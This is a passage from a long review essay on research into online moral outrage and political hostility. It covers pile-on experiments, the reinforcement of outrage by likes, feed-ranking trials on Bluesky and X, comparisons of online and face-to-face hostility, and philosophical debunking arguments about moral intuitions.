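A pile-on can also change what onlookers think of the people who take part. Stanford University's *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying* (2018) describes six experiments by the psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, with a total of 3,377 participants. In one, participants saw a photograph that a charity worker had posted of herself at Arlington National Cemetery, making an obscene gesture and pretending to shout beside a sign asking for silence and respect. Participants approved of a comment condemning her when it was the only one, but thought worse of the same comment when many others had echoed it.

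The first critic lost credit because of replies that other people wrote later. Sawaoka's description of the dilemma closely fits this change in scale: "A collection of individually praiseworthy actions may cumulatively result in an unjust outcome."

In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How viral outrage can backfire*, participants felt more sympathy for an offender who had received ten angry replies than for one who had received two, even when the researchers described him as a white supremacist. They pitied a rising comedian as much as an ordinary user. But when participants had to write an angry reply of their own, the number of earlier replies no longer affected their sympathy. People who join a pile-on may therefore fail to notice how it looks to outsiders.

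The effect was modest, at 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale of disapproval, according to Discover Magazine. It might be larger for a real pile-on with thousands of replies, or smaller if onlookers read only the first few. A forager band could also produce ten critics, and a camp might well have felt the same pity for someone when a third of its members turned on him, so the experiments do not show that this reaction is new. The internet makes it easier for a dispute to reach the point where pity sets in.

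In later studies, published in 2020, Sawaoka and Monin tested whether a pile-on persuades onlookers that the offender deserves blame. Participants who read many angry replies felt both more outrage and more sympathy than those who read a few. These feelings offset each other, so participants were no more willing to condemn or punish the offender. The extra replies therefore hurt the target without persuading onlookers. They might still deter others from posting something similar, but the studies did not test this.

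### Learning from likes

Outrage may also grow over time as people learn which of their posts earn approval. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about United Airlines after a video showed a passenger being dragged off an overbooked plane.

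To find outrage in so many tweets, the researchers used 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. A tweet counted as outrage if its author seemed to react to a moral violation with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted punishment. The classifier matched the human labels 75 per cent of the time, and on a smaller set of tweets it was about as consistent as trained experts. It can easily misclassify a single tweet but is more reliable for tracking changes across thousands.

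The researchers looked for two kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, people repeat what has brought them rewards. In norm learning, they copy the people around them.

To test whether likes and shares reinforce outrage, the researchers compared how much outrage each user expressed on a given day with the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. They controlled for how often the user tweeted, their number of followers, and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback on outrage doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Someone who usually posts ten outraged tweets a day would then post one extra every three to five days.

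This effect is small, and it was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest it could add up over time or across a large network, but they did not measure whether it does. Users also expressed more outrage after getting more likes than their average for the previous week. Getting fewer likes than usual reduced outrage in only one of the two groups, perhaps because people notice a like more readily than the absence of one.

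The evidence for norm learning came from each user's network, the people they followed or were followed by. Users in politically more extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for the users' own politics. They also responded less to likes. They may have already learned from their feeds that outrage was normal, and so learned little more from likes.

Tweets alone cannot prove that likes cause outrage. If a scandal gets worse overnight, an angry tweet may get many likes on the first day, and its author may tweet angrily again on the second because the news is worse. The researchers checked for events that affected everybody on a given day, but some news matters only to some users. People who are often outraged may also choose to follow others with extreme views, in which case the network did not create the habit.

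Two experiments with 120 people each addressed these problems. In the first, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network. For half the participants, nine tweets expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Everyone then made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one on the same topic, and could earn a bonus for collecting likes. Participants' first choice tended to match the tone of the feed they had seen. Because outraged tweets earned more likes on average, both groups chose more of them as they went on.

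In the second experiment, tweets that matched the feed got the likes, and participants with the neutral feed learned to choose neutral tweets. People can thus learn either restraint or outrage from likes. If the audience rewards anger, ordinary learning is enough to produce this part of the escalation, without a special instinct that misfires online. However, all the participants were liberals posting to an imaginary audience for money, so the experiments show that such learning can happen but not how strong it is in daily life.

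There could still be a mismatch in whose approval people learn from. In a village, the people who approve of a rebuke have to keep living with its target, which gives them a reason to discourage excess. On Twitter, approval comes mostly from followers who share the critic's views and will never meet the target.

### Seeing more anger than people feel

Readers also overestimate how angry other people are. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they posted a message, then asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the text. Readers thought the writers were angrier than they had reported being. The gap was wider among readers who spent more time on social media learning about politics.

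Participants in further experiments judged a whole network to be more outraged when their feeds consisted of messages whose anger readers tended to overestimate. They also thought the network's members held more extreme views, disliked their opponents more and found hostile messages more acceptable.

One explanation is that strong words have become a misleading sign of anger. Confronting someone face to face takes nerve, so a person who did it was probably very angry. An angry post takes little effort and may earn likes, but readers may still judge it as they would a face-to-face confrontation. The people who wrote the posts may also have understated their anger when a researcher asked about it, in which case readers were less mistaken than they seemed.

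Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalysed the data. An error had duplicated some observations in the first three of the five studies, but all the reported effects remained after he corrected it, so a calculation mistake is unlikely to explain them. Testing whether the effects are general would require a study with new participants.

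### Three feeds on Bluesky

What people see also depends on how a platform ranks posts. Most large platforms rank them by engagement, which means putting first the posts that a user is most likely to like, share or answer. Outside researchers can rarely change these rankings, but Bluesky, a smaller platform, lets people use feeds that others have built. In 2026, Brady, in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reported an experiment that he and ten colleagues ran there around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned about 2,000 active users to one of three feeds for eight weeks:

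- The chronological feed put the newest posts first.
- The engagement feed imitated the ranking on large platforms.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement ranking, but moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and up if they were constructive.

The researchers defined a toxic post as one so rude or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

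The engagement feed showed people more outrage than the chronological one. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), moral outrage and political content increased most, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so this is strong evidence that engagement ranking itself promotes outrage.

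However, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people with the engagement feed were not detectably more likely to like, share or write divisive posts. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with such posts at all, and a small minority produced most of the activity. This counts against the simple explanation that seeing outrage makes ordinary users outraged.

For most kinds of divisive content, the study could rule out only very large changes, such as engagement more than doubling. It could not have detected an effect as small as the 2 to 3 per cent in the Twitter study. The two studies also examined different influences, one being rewards for a person's own posts and the other exposure to other people's.

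Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed led users to believe that people in their network disliked the other party more. But its users also underestimated how acceptable their network found toxic language, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Brady suggests that users saw other people objecting to toxic posts and concluded that the network disapproved. If so, public rebukes still helped onlookers learn the limits of acceptable behavior, as they would in a small group, but made those limits look stricter than they were. Northwestern's announcement quotes Brady as describing the opposite error, but it also calls the direction of the error unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's account better.

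Users of the diversified feed saw less outrage and toxic content than users of the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. They logged in about as often. The experiment lasted only two months, on a platform whose users lean left, so it can't show what years of exposure do or how users of a more politically mixed network would respond.

An experiment on X did find a change in feelings. Stanford University (2025) describes a tool that moved posts lower in users' feeds when the posts expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as calls to jail the other side's supporters. About 1,200 people took part over ten days during the 2024 campaign. Those who saw fewer of these posts came to view the opposing party more favourably, whichever party they supported. Seeing hostile posts can therefore affect how people feel about opponents, even if it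 does not make them post more angrily.

### When a rebuke spreads the offence

On X, replying to an offensive post may have helped to spread similar posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes an audit of X's feed in September and October 2024. The researchers asked 715 American users about their values and used a browser extension to record what X showed them. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect their values, while posts that X's algorithm promoted tended to conflict with those values.

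Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8 per cent of users' interactions, but X's algorithm appeared to weight them heavily, and people often replied to posts they disagreed with. Someone who replied to an offensive post to condemn it could therefore expect to see more posts like it. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, perhaps because they argued more with opponents or because X carried more right-wing content.

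The payoff of a rebuke was different on X. A rebuke in a camp makes an offence less attractive to repeat, but X treated rebukes as evidence of interest, so even a critic who was right about the offence could encourage more of it.

The audit only observed the feed, so it can't establish how much the replies contributed. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had favoured replies and that angry replies led people to see more provocative posts. He said that X had since changed the algorithm to give much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that provocative content had fallen about tenfold. If that figure is even roughly right, much of the problem came from a setting that engineers could change, whatever people's instincts may be.

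### Outrage as a tool for people without power

The pile-ons that Sawaoka and Monin studied mostly targeted individuals, some with little power. Three thousand angry messages may be a cruel punishment for one bad joke, but a large number of critics may be necessary to get any response from a company or a government. An airline that has injured a passenger, for example, can ignore ten complaints.

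Easy ways to express outrage are also most useful to people who would otherwise risk a lot by speaking. Crockett, who thinks much online outrage is counterproductive, makes an exception for #MeToo, the movement in which people shared their experiences of sexual harassment and assault. Most victims never go to the police, partly because reporting can be so hard on them. Social media may help them to expose repeat offenders by making it less hard to speak out. She adds that the movement reached people across political divides and expressed solidarity more than outrage. Robertson and colleagues also acknowledge that the internet has given a voice to people whom mainstream media ignored, and that many observers credit it with helping to start the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter protests.

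On Bluesky, about one in ten posts that a classifier labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, for example by proposing a policy while condemning a wrong. A platform that hid all outrage would hide these constructive posts too.

It is less clear that online outrage leads to action. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by psychologist Stefan Leach and colleagues of 24,785 Change.org petitions and more than 1.2 million posts that linked to them. Posts that expressed more outrage got more likes and shares, but their petitions did not collect more signatures. Among petitions shared equally widely, those promoted with more outrage had slightly fewer signatures. Petitions collected more signatures when the posts stressed taking action, belonging to a group or caring for others, although these posts did not spread as far.

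Leach suggests that condemning an injustice may satisfy people enough that they feel no need to sign a petition. The data can't confirm this, because causes that provoke outrage may differ from other causes in ways that also affect signatures. Signing is also only one form of action, and Leach says he would not want readers to conclude that outrage has no value.

Protests show a similar gap between attention and results. Robertson and colleagues report that nonviolent protests organised through social media have been larger than most earlier movements but have changed policy far less. They think this is because online ties produce broad but shallow commitment. Another possible reason is that a large crowd is now weaker evidence to a government that the organisers could also run a strike or an election campaign, because they can gather one with a week of angry posts rather than months of meetings.

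Outrage also benefits some groups more than others. In 2021, Brady and colleagues cited earlier research which found that men gain more status from anger than women do, and that anger mobilises white people in politics more than Black people. Making outrage easier to express may therefore give people with little power a voice while still bringing larger rewards to those who already had more power.

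## Do online settings make people more hostile than they are face to face?

Most research on online outrage compares one online setting with another, such as two ways of ranking posts, so it can't show whether people are more hostile online than face to face. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) compared online and face-to-face political discussions. Its eight studies, with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark, are the most direct test of a mismatch claim about modern social life. Petersen also helped develop the evolutionary theory of folk economics, so he had no general objection to evolutionary explanations.

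Participants agreed that online discussions are nastier. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean a more positive tone, Americans gave political discussions an average of 0.49 face to face and 0.35 online. Danes gave them 0.60 and 0.36.

### Change, selection and perception

In person, facial expressions and eye contact help people to feel for each other, as Khan, in *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, explains in a summary of the research. Online discussions often lack these cues, and anonymity and speed may make anger harder to control. If human psychology suits face-to-face conversation, Bor and Petersen reasoned, the difference in tone could arise in three ways:

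- Change: people become more hostile online than they are in person.
- Selection: online discussions attract hostile people or put off peaceful ones.
- Perception: people read more hostility into online messages than the messages contain.

Online discussions could be nastier because nastier people are more likely to join them, even if no individual behaves differently online. *A functionalist approach to online trolling*, for example, suggests that people with sadistic or psychopathic traits may seek out anonymous settings because they can be cruel there without being recognised.

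### Equally hostile in both places

In four surveys, Bor and Petersen asked people how often they had been hostile in political discussions. The first three covered comments that others could take as offensive or threatening, and their online questions also covered bans and comments that a site had deleted. The fourth used identical questions for online and face-to-face discussions, such as how often people had cursed, made fun of opponents or bullied someone. Scores run from 0 (never) to 1 (several times a day).

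| Survey | People | Average hostility in person | Average hostility online | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Denmark | 954 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| United States, second | 998 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| United States, third | 770 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The correlations show that the people who are most hostile online are also the most hostile in person. By themselves, they can't rule out an effect of the internet, because the correlation would be 1 even if everyone were exactly twice as hostile online as in person.

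The averages are better evidence, and average hostility was not higher online in any of the surveys. The internet also did not seem to make otherwise peaceful people hostile. People who reported no hostility in person had predicted online hostility scores between 0.003 and 0.028.

People might give matching answers about online and face-to-face settings just to seem consistent, so in two of the surveys Bor and Petersen randomised which setting the questions covered first and compared only the answers to the first set. Hostility was about 0.05 lower online in one survey and not detectably different in the other.

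Hostile people tended to score highly on status-driven risk taking, a willingness to accept danger for money, power or prestige. The 14-item questionnaire includes questions about whether people would enjoy being famous and powerful despite a high risk of assassination, and whether they would give up ten years of life to become a billionaire. In the first American survey, people at the top of the scale scored 0.29 higher for hostility than otherwise similar people at the bottom, both online and in person. In Denmark, the difference was 0.42 online and 0.45 in person.

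Bor and Petersen conclude that much political hostility is a deliberate way of seeking status rather than a side effect of communicating online. Their questionnaire can't show that status is the motive, since the same people may be ambitious, reckless and rude for other reasons. But people who had difficulty controlling their emotions were also more hostile, and this link was about as strong in person as online. If the internet made anger especially hard to control, the link should have been stronger online.

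### Peaceful people stay away

The surveys gave limited support to the selection explanation. In the first American survey and the Danish one, people with a low status drive avoided political discussions online more than they did in person. The chance that a discussion partner had an above-median status drive was 59 per cent online and 52 per cent in person in the American survey, and 62 and 56 per cent in the Danish one. In the third American survey, there was almost no difference between the two settings.

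Online political discussions thus seem to lose some peaceful people rather than attract extra hostile ones. Bor and Petersen suggest that peaceful people would like to avoid all political discussions but find this harder offline, for example at a family dinner, than online, where they can scroll past an argument.

In one experiment, 1,923 people chose between a political post and a non-political one, and the researchers varied how hostile the political post was. Participants with aggressive personalities chose the political post more often, but greater hostility put them off about as much as it did everyone else, so they did not seem to be seeking conflict.

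### Reading tone and witnessing attacks

Bor and Petersen tested whether the setting affects how people perceive political comments by asking 1,317 Americans to judge four sharply worded ones. They varied whether a comment came up in person (at a dinner party or public meeting) or online (in a private chat group or public forum). Participants found the comments no more offensive online than in person, and slightly less inappropriate.

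In another experiment, 1,640 people replied to a post about immigration and tried to match its tone. Their replies were milder than the originals by about 12 points out of 100. If people tend to overestimate the hostility of online messages, the replies should have been harsher. The task was artificial because participants were copying a tone rather than defending themselves, and the experiment had no face-to-face version.

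The settings differed more in whose quarrels people saw. In the final study, Danes and Americans said how often they witnessed attacks on strangers, on people they knew and on themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates were:

| Target of the attack | US, in person | US, online | Denmark, in person | Denmark, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| People they knew | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
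| Themselves | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Most of the extra hostility people saw online was therefore aimed at strangers. Bor and Petersen think this partly explains why online discussions feel more hostile. Thousands of people can read an argument under a news story, far more than would witness one at a dinner table.

### Thirty countries

Denmark and the United States are rich democracies, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 social media users in 30 countries, including Sweden, Turkey, Iraq and Indonesia.

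In every country, people who were more hostile online were also more hostile in person. Someone one standard deviation above average in offline hostility was typically about 0.77 standard deviations above average online. Status-driven risk taking also predicted online hostility in every country, with a coefficient of 0.32. Dislike of opposing political groups, which many people blame for online hostility, did not predict it.

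The researchers asked people in each country how often they had seen content that attacked people like them. Swedes averaged 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one incident a month. Turks had the highest average, 0.46, or close to two or three incidents a month. The United States was near the middle. Averages were about 0.05 lower in countries that were one standard deviation more democratic, and about 0.03 higher in countries where income inequality was one standard deviation greater.

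Many of the same platforms operate in Sweden and Turkey, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though people in the two countries may use different sites. Differences between their populations may explain part of it. People in less democratic countries had a higher status drive on average. These countries also tended to have younger populations, and young men were the most hostile group online. Adults under 35 make up 28 per cent of the population in Sweden, the most democratic country in the study, and 50 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, the least democratic.

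Events outside the platforms also matter. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* argues that divisive political events offline make online discussions more hostile.

Bor and colleagues acknowledge that the internet could also make the wider society more hostile. Some people may become radicalised online and then turn hostile in person. If years of online argument had made people ruder in person too, hostility would now be equal in both settings, even though the internet had raised it in both. A survey that compares the same people's behaviour in two settings today can't detect such a change.

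### What equal scores could hide

The comparison between online and offline hostility relies on self-reports. Someone who insults a stranger by text may never learn that it hurt, because they can't see the reaction as they would face to face. Mismatch theorists expect this missing feedback to make people more hostile online, but it could also lead people to underreport their online hostility. The questions about bans and deleted comments only partly solve this problem.

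Self-reports of hostility are somewhat related to behaviour. In one of Bor and Petersen's experiments, people who had reported more hostility wrote more hostile comments. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) found that Reddit users' accounts of their own incivility matched the toxicity of their posts. Self-reports can therefore help identify the more hostile people, but people may not be equally honest about, or equally aware of, their hostility online and face to face.

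People may also be hostile in a larger share of their online discussions, even if the total amount of hostility is the same in both settings. In the first American survey, people reported as much hostility online as in person, although they scored lower for how often they talked about politics online (0.18) than in person (0.25). The third American survey counts against this explanation, because people talked about politics almost equally often in both settings (0.29 and 0.28) and were still equally hostile.

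Finally, the surveys treated the internet as one place. A family chat group may make people more polite while an anonymous forum makes them ruder, and an average across both would hide the difference. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* also cites a meta-analysis in which most predictors of online aggression still predicted it after controlling for offline misbehaviour, so online aggression may have some causes of its own.

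### Hidden eyes

Psychologists use the term online disinhibition effect for a loosening of people's usual restraint on the internet, which can lead to candour and generosity as well as abuse. Experiments can vary one feature of a setting at a time. To study abusive disinhibition, Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, had 142 Israeli students discuss a dilemma in pairs by online chat, and varied whether partners were anonymous, could see each other and made eye contact.

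Lack of eye contact increased hostile language the most. Neither anonymity nor invisibility had a detectable effect of its own. According to Scientific American, participants were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden.

This supports the mechanism mismatch theorists propose, in which a missing cue weakens restraint. But 71 pairs split across eight conditions leave only about nine pairs in each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. All the pairs typed rather than having an ordinary conversation. Near-constant eye contact through a close-up camera is also unusual and might make anybody cautious.

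Lapidot-Lefler and Barak review earlier experiments that did include face-to-face groups. In 1984, Kiesler and colleagues found that people who argued over moral dilemmas by computer were more abusive than those who did so in person. In 2000, Castellá and colleagues found that abuse was rare but more common in text discussions than in person or by video. The role of anonymity is less clear. In 2001, Douglas and McGarty found more abuse from people whose names or addresses were known than from anonymous or face-to-face participants.

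These results are some evidence that the medium can affect hostility. They can still be compatible with Bor and Petersen's surveys, because people at home can choose where to argue and when to stop, unlike people in a laboratory, who discuss whatever the researchers give them. The lack of eye contact could make a given argument harsher, but people could also avoid enough online arguments to keep their total hostility about the same.

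### Ordinary people in a bad mood

Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested whether circumstances could lead ordinary people to troll, which they defined broadly enough to include off-topic remarks as well as swearing and personal attacks. They gave 667 Americans either an easy quiz or a very hard one, and the hard quiz put people in a worse mood. Participants then commented on an article about the 2016 Democratic primary, beneath three earlier comments that were either civil or abusive. Two judges who didn't know which condition a post came from labelled the following shares as trolling:

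| | Civil earlier comments | Abusive earlier comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

A small group of habitual trolls can't easily explain these differences, because the researchers decided which quiz and comments each person got. But all the participants were online, and a bad mood and rude company probably make people nastier face to face too. The experiment shows that circumstances affect hostility, but it doesn't show that online circumstances are worse than offline ones.

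Cheng and colleagues also examined more than 16 million comments on CNN.com. Of the posts that readers flagged, 26 per cent came from users with no flagged posts in earlier discussions. That figure overstates the contribution of occasional offenders, since every habitual troll also has a first flagged post. Users who had just received their first flag were about twice as likely as comparable users to have their next post in a different discussion flagged (4.6 per cent compared with 2.1). The risk fell as they waited longer before posting again, possibly because their tempers cooled, or because people with more self-control wait longer.

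Changes to a site may also reduce abuse. *A new variation of modern prejudice* reports that after the South Korean portal Naver made commenters' histories public, comments fell by 38 per cent and malicious comments by 70 per cent. On these figures, the malicious share of comments roughly halved (0.30 ÷ 0.62 = 0.48). A public history restores some of the accountability that a person has in a village. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and some of the worst commenters may have moved to other sites.

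### Usenet to Twitter

If modern platform features were the main cause of hostility, discussions should have been much more civil before those features existed. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) used an automatic classifier to measure toxicity in about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. Their definition of toxicity was much the same as in the Bluesky experiment.

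About 8 per cent of comments in a politics group on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, were toxic between 1992 and 2005. The figure for news discussions on Twitter between 2020 and 2022 was 7 per cent. Usenet did not rank posts by engagement, so discussions can be toxic without such rankings. The comparison is rough because the topics differ and a classifier may misjudge old slang.

Toxicity varies much more between online communities than between these two periods. Toxic comments made up 1 per cent of a science forum on Reddit and 19 per cent of the politics section of Voat, a platform with little moderation. Part of this difference may come from who joins and what moderators delete. Users may also adjust to the community they are in, as *From toxicity to conformity* argues happens on Telegram.

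The long-run data don't show that online discussion is as civil as face-to-face conversation, because nobody has comparable records of face-to-face conversation. We would also expect a steady rate of hostility if it were caused by people not seeing each other's faces, since most Usenet users couldn't see each other either.

### A small effect and a large audience

The finding that online and offline hostility are about equal is compatible with the evidence that likes encourage outrage, because the measured effect of likes is small. In the Twitter study, a doubling of feedback raised outrage by 2 to 3 per cent. A 3 per cent rise in the average hostility score from the first American survey, 0.07, would add about 0.002. Bor and Petersen's tests could rule out an online excess of 0.01 or more, but not one that small.

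Outrage also differs from hostility, so a rise in outrage need not produce an equal rise in hostility. Someone can condemn an airline for injuring a passenger without abusing anyone, or mock an opponent who has done nothing wrong.

People can encounter much more hostility online than face to face even if nobody behaves any worse there. Suppose that 30 people in a town of 1,000 each insult someone once a week. If five others hear each insult, the average resident hears one about every seven weeks. If the same 30 people post their insults online, where 200 residents read each one, the average resident sees six a week, or 40 times as many.

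The most hostile people may also have larger audiences. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked survey answers to more than nine million posts. Hostile users tended to be more interested in politics and to know more about it. They also posted more often and had more followers.

In Bor and Petersen's surveys, most of the hostility seems to come from a minority. The first American survey had an average of 0.07, which is close to "never", and a standard deviation of 0.17, which suggests that many people reported little or no hostility and a few reported a lot. Avalle and colleagues found that about one user in 1,000 to 10,000 was extremely toxic. However, most active users had written at least one toxic comment, so removing the worst offenders would still leave some hostility.

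### The version that survives

The evidence does not support the claim that going online generally makes peaceful people hostile. It better supports the narrower claim that particular conditions, such as a lack of eye contact or abusive earlier comments, make some exchanges worse. How much these conditions add to hostility in daily life is still unknown, and only the lack of eye contact clearly fits a mismatch explanation.

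The mismatch claim is best supported for what people infer from the hostility they see online. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found that the overestimates were consistent and substantial across three studies of 1,090 people. Frequent insults on a large platform, like the story of Lazy Robert, are a false cue to what most people are like.

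This differs from the perception prediction that Bor and Petersen tested, which was that people find the same words more offensive online. Their participants did not. People can judge every insult correctly and still misjudge how many others would write one.

An evolved response to witnessing attacks might explain why people overestimate how many users are hostile, but so might a failure to allow for the size of the audience. Researchers could test these explanations by telling people how few users write most of the abuse. If people then corrected their estimates but still felt surrounded by enemies, that would favour an automatic response to seeing attacks over a mistake about numbers, though they could have learned that response rather than inherited it.

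## Does a changed environment discredit a moral intuition?

Someone who overestimates how many people post insults can check the estimate against a count, but no count can show whether a moral judgement is right. So showing that a moral heuristic no longer suits its surroundings leaves open both whether it still does what it used to do, such as bringing its user help in return, and whether the judgements it produces are right.

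A moral habit can lose its original function and still seem admirable. If a commuter helps strangers carry suitcases up the station stairs and never meets them again, his habit no longer serves its old function of earning help in return. Many people would admire it more than a favour between neighbours, because he could not expect anything back.

A moral rule can also be wrong while still serving its original function. An official who gives jobs to his cousins still helps his family, but he passes over better candidates. Gigerenzer quotes Darwin's remark that if people grew up in the conditions of hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. As Singer argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the direction of evolution has no necessary connection with moral progress.

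### The child in the pond

The best-known challenge to an intuition about strangers began with an argument that does not mention evolution. By November 1971, war, poverty and a cyclone had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Singer (1971), in *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He plainly ought to wade in, even though it would muddy his clothes. Yet people who buy clothes they don't need, instead of sending the money to save a refugee, rarely think they have done anything wrong. Singer judges both cases by the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

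He accepts that nearness may once have been a sensible guide. People could see what a neighbour needed and get help to him, but knew little about a famine on another continent. Relief organisations can now direct aid to a distant refugee almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on her own street. The rule of helping those nearby first has therefore lost much of its practical justification, whether people inherited it or learned it.

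The number of possible helpers also misleads people. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would have cost £464 million, and total aid so far was about £65 million, or 14 per cent. If £5 from everyone in a similar position would have been enough, a donor might conclude that she owed only £5. Singer replies that this would follow only if the others were giving too. Equal division works among a few neighbours who can see who has paid, but here it would leave most of the money unraised.

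Singer also considers why people condemn theft but not a failure to give. A society can't survive if its members rob each other, but it doesn't need them to give to outsiders. He says that this may explain the distinction but that it doesn't justify it.

### The argument for distrust

In 2005, Singer added an evolutionary explanation, using the psychologist Joshua Greene's research on trolley problems. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone throws a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people would throw the switch. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people would refuse. Greene found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered such close-up violence. Singer suggests that our ancestors could attack each other only at close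 quarters, so pushing provokes an old emotional response that throwing a switch does not. This history is too simple, because prehistoric people could already kill from a distance with spears, but remote killing by machinery is certainly recent.

Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the moral mind to a camera. Its automatic settings are gut reactions, efficient but inflexible, and its manual mode is conscious reasoning, flexible but inefficient. Ethical Psychology (2015) quotes the principle he drew from this, that on unfamiliar moral problems "we ought to rely less on automatic settings". By unfamiliar he means problems for which evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared us. Blumenthal-Barby, in *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, discusses the example of helping distant people by donating over the internet.

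This is a debunking argument, one that tries to weaken a belief by explaining where it came from. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Quick moral responses come from evolution, culture and personal experience.
2. A response formed in one set of conditions is reliable in another only if its cues still mean what they did and the act still has similar effects.
3. Some modern problems, such as famine on another continent, do not meet this condition.
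4. Quick responses to those problems are therefore weak evidence of what is right.
5. Conscious reasoning can take the new conditions into account.
6. On those problems, people should therefore rely less on quick responses and more on reasoning.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) reaches the milder conclusion that moral heuristics produce errors that people can recognise without agreeing on a contentious moral theory. One example is an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which participants chose between two cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two thirds chose the first car, almost doubling their risk. When the airbag was not mentioned, participants preferred a risk of 1.01 per cent to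 one of 2 per cent.

Sunstein's explanation is that people apply a rule against rewarding betrayal. The rule makes sense for a babysitter who steals, but not for an airbag, which cannot be disloyal. The participants were risking their own lives, so their choice comes close to an uncontroversial error. But that also makes it a less clear example of a moral error, because they may have disliked the idea of being killed by an airbag.

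The three writers also recommend different remedies. Singer wants philosophers to stop testing moral theories by how well they match common intuitions, and to look for judgements with a rational basis. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he argues that research on heuristics weakens a standard objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Sunstein would keep most moral heuristics, which may do better than any practical alternative, but he considers even very firm intuitions open to question. He especially distrusts intuitions about bizarre invented cases. Greene would trust intuition in everyday dealings within a group and use reasoning for unfamiliar problems and for disputes between groups with different values. He thinks this favours consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge conduct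 by its results.

### Deciding which features matter

Step 2 raises the question of what a response is supposed to be reliable at, since evolved responses spread by helping people reproduce, not by being right. If a debunker says that our intuitions never tracked morality, the change of environment adds nothing to her argument. If she says instead that they led to good judgments in the band and lead to bad ones now, she needs a moral standard to tell the good judgments from the bad.

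Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, raises a similar objection against Greene and Singer. He argues that their conclusions either rest on a bad inference from facts about the brain or depend on prior moral intuitions about which features of a case matter. If they depend on those intuitions, the brain scans are irrelevant. Applied to the pond, the objection is that we can call the weaker response to distant suffering a mistake only if we already think distance has no moral importance, and then we don't need an evolutionary explanation to reach that conclusion.

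The history could still help someone who is undecided. If she treats her weak feelings about distant famine as evidence that her duty is weak, she should give them less weight once she learns that they would be weak even if the duty were strong. But she would still need an argument about how strong the duty is.

Greene's appeal to unfamiliarity is meant to avoid Berker's objection, because it does not depend on whether distance or physical force matters. But it requires a way to tell which problems are unfamiliar, and Dale (2020) concludes in *Neurons and normativity* that we should abandon the concept of unfamiliarity. Online giving, for example, is hard to classify because the donor is both paying a charity by card, which is new, and deciding whether to feed a hungry stranger, which is a very old problem.

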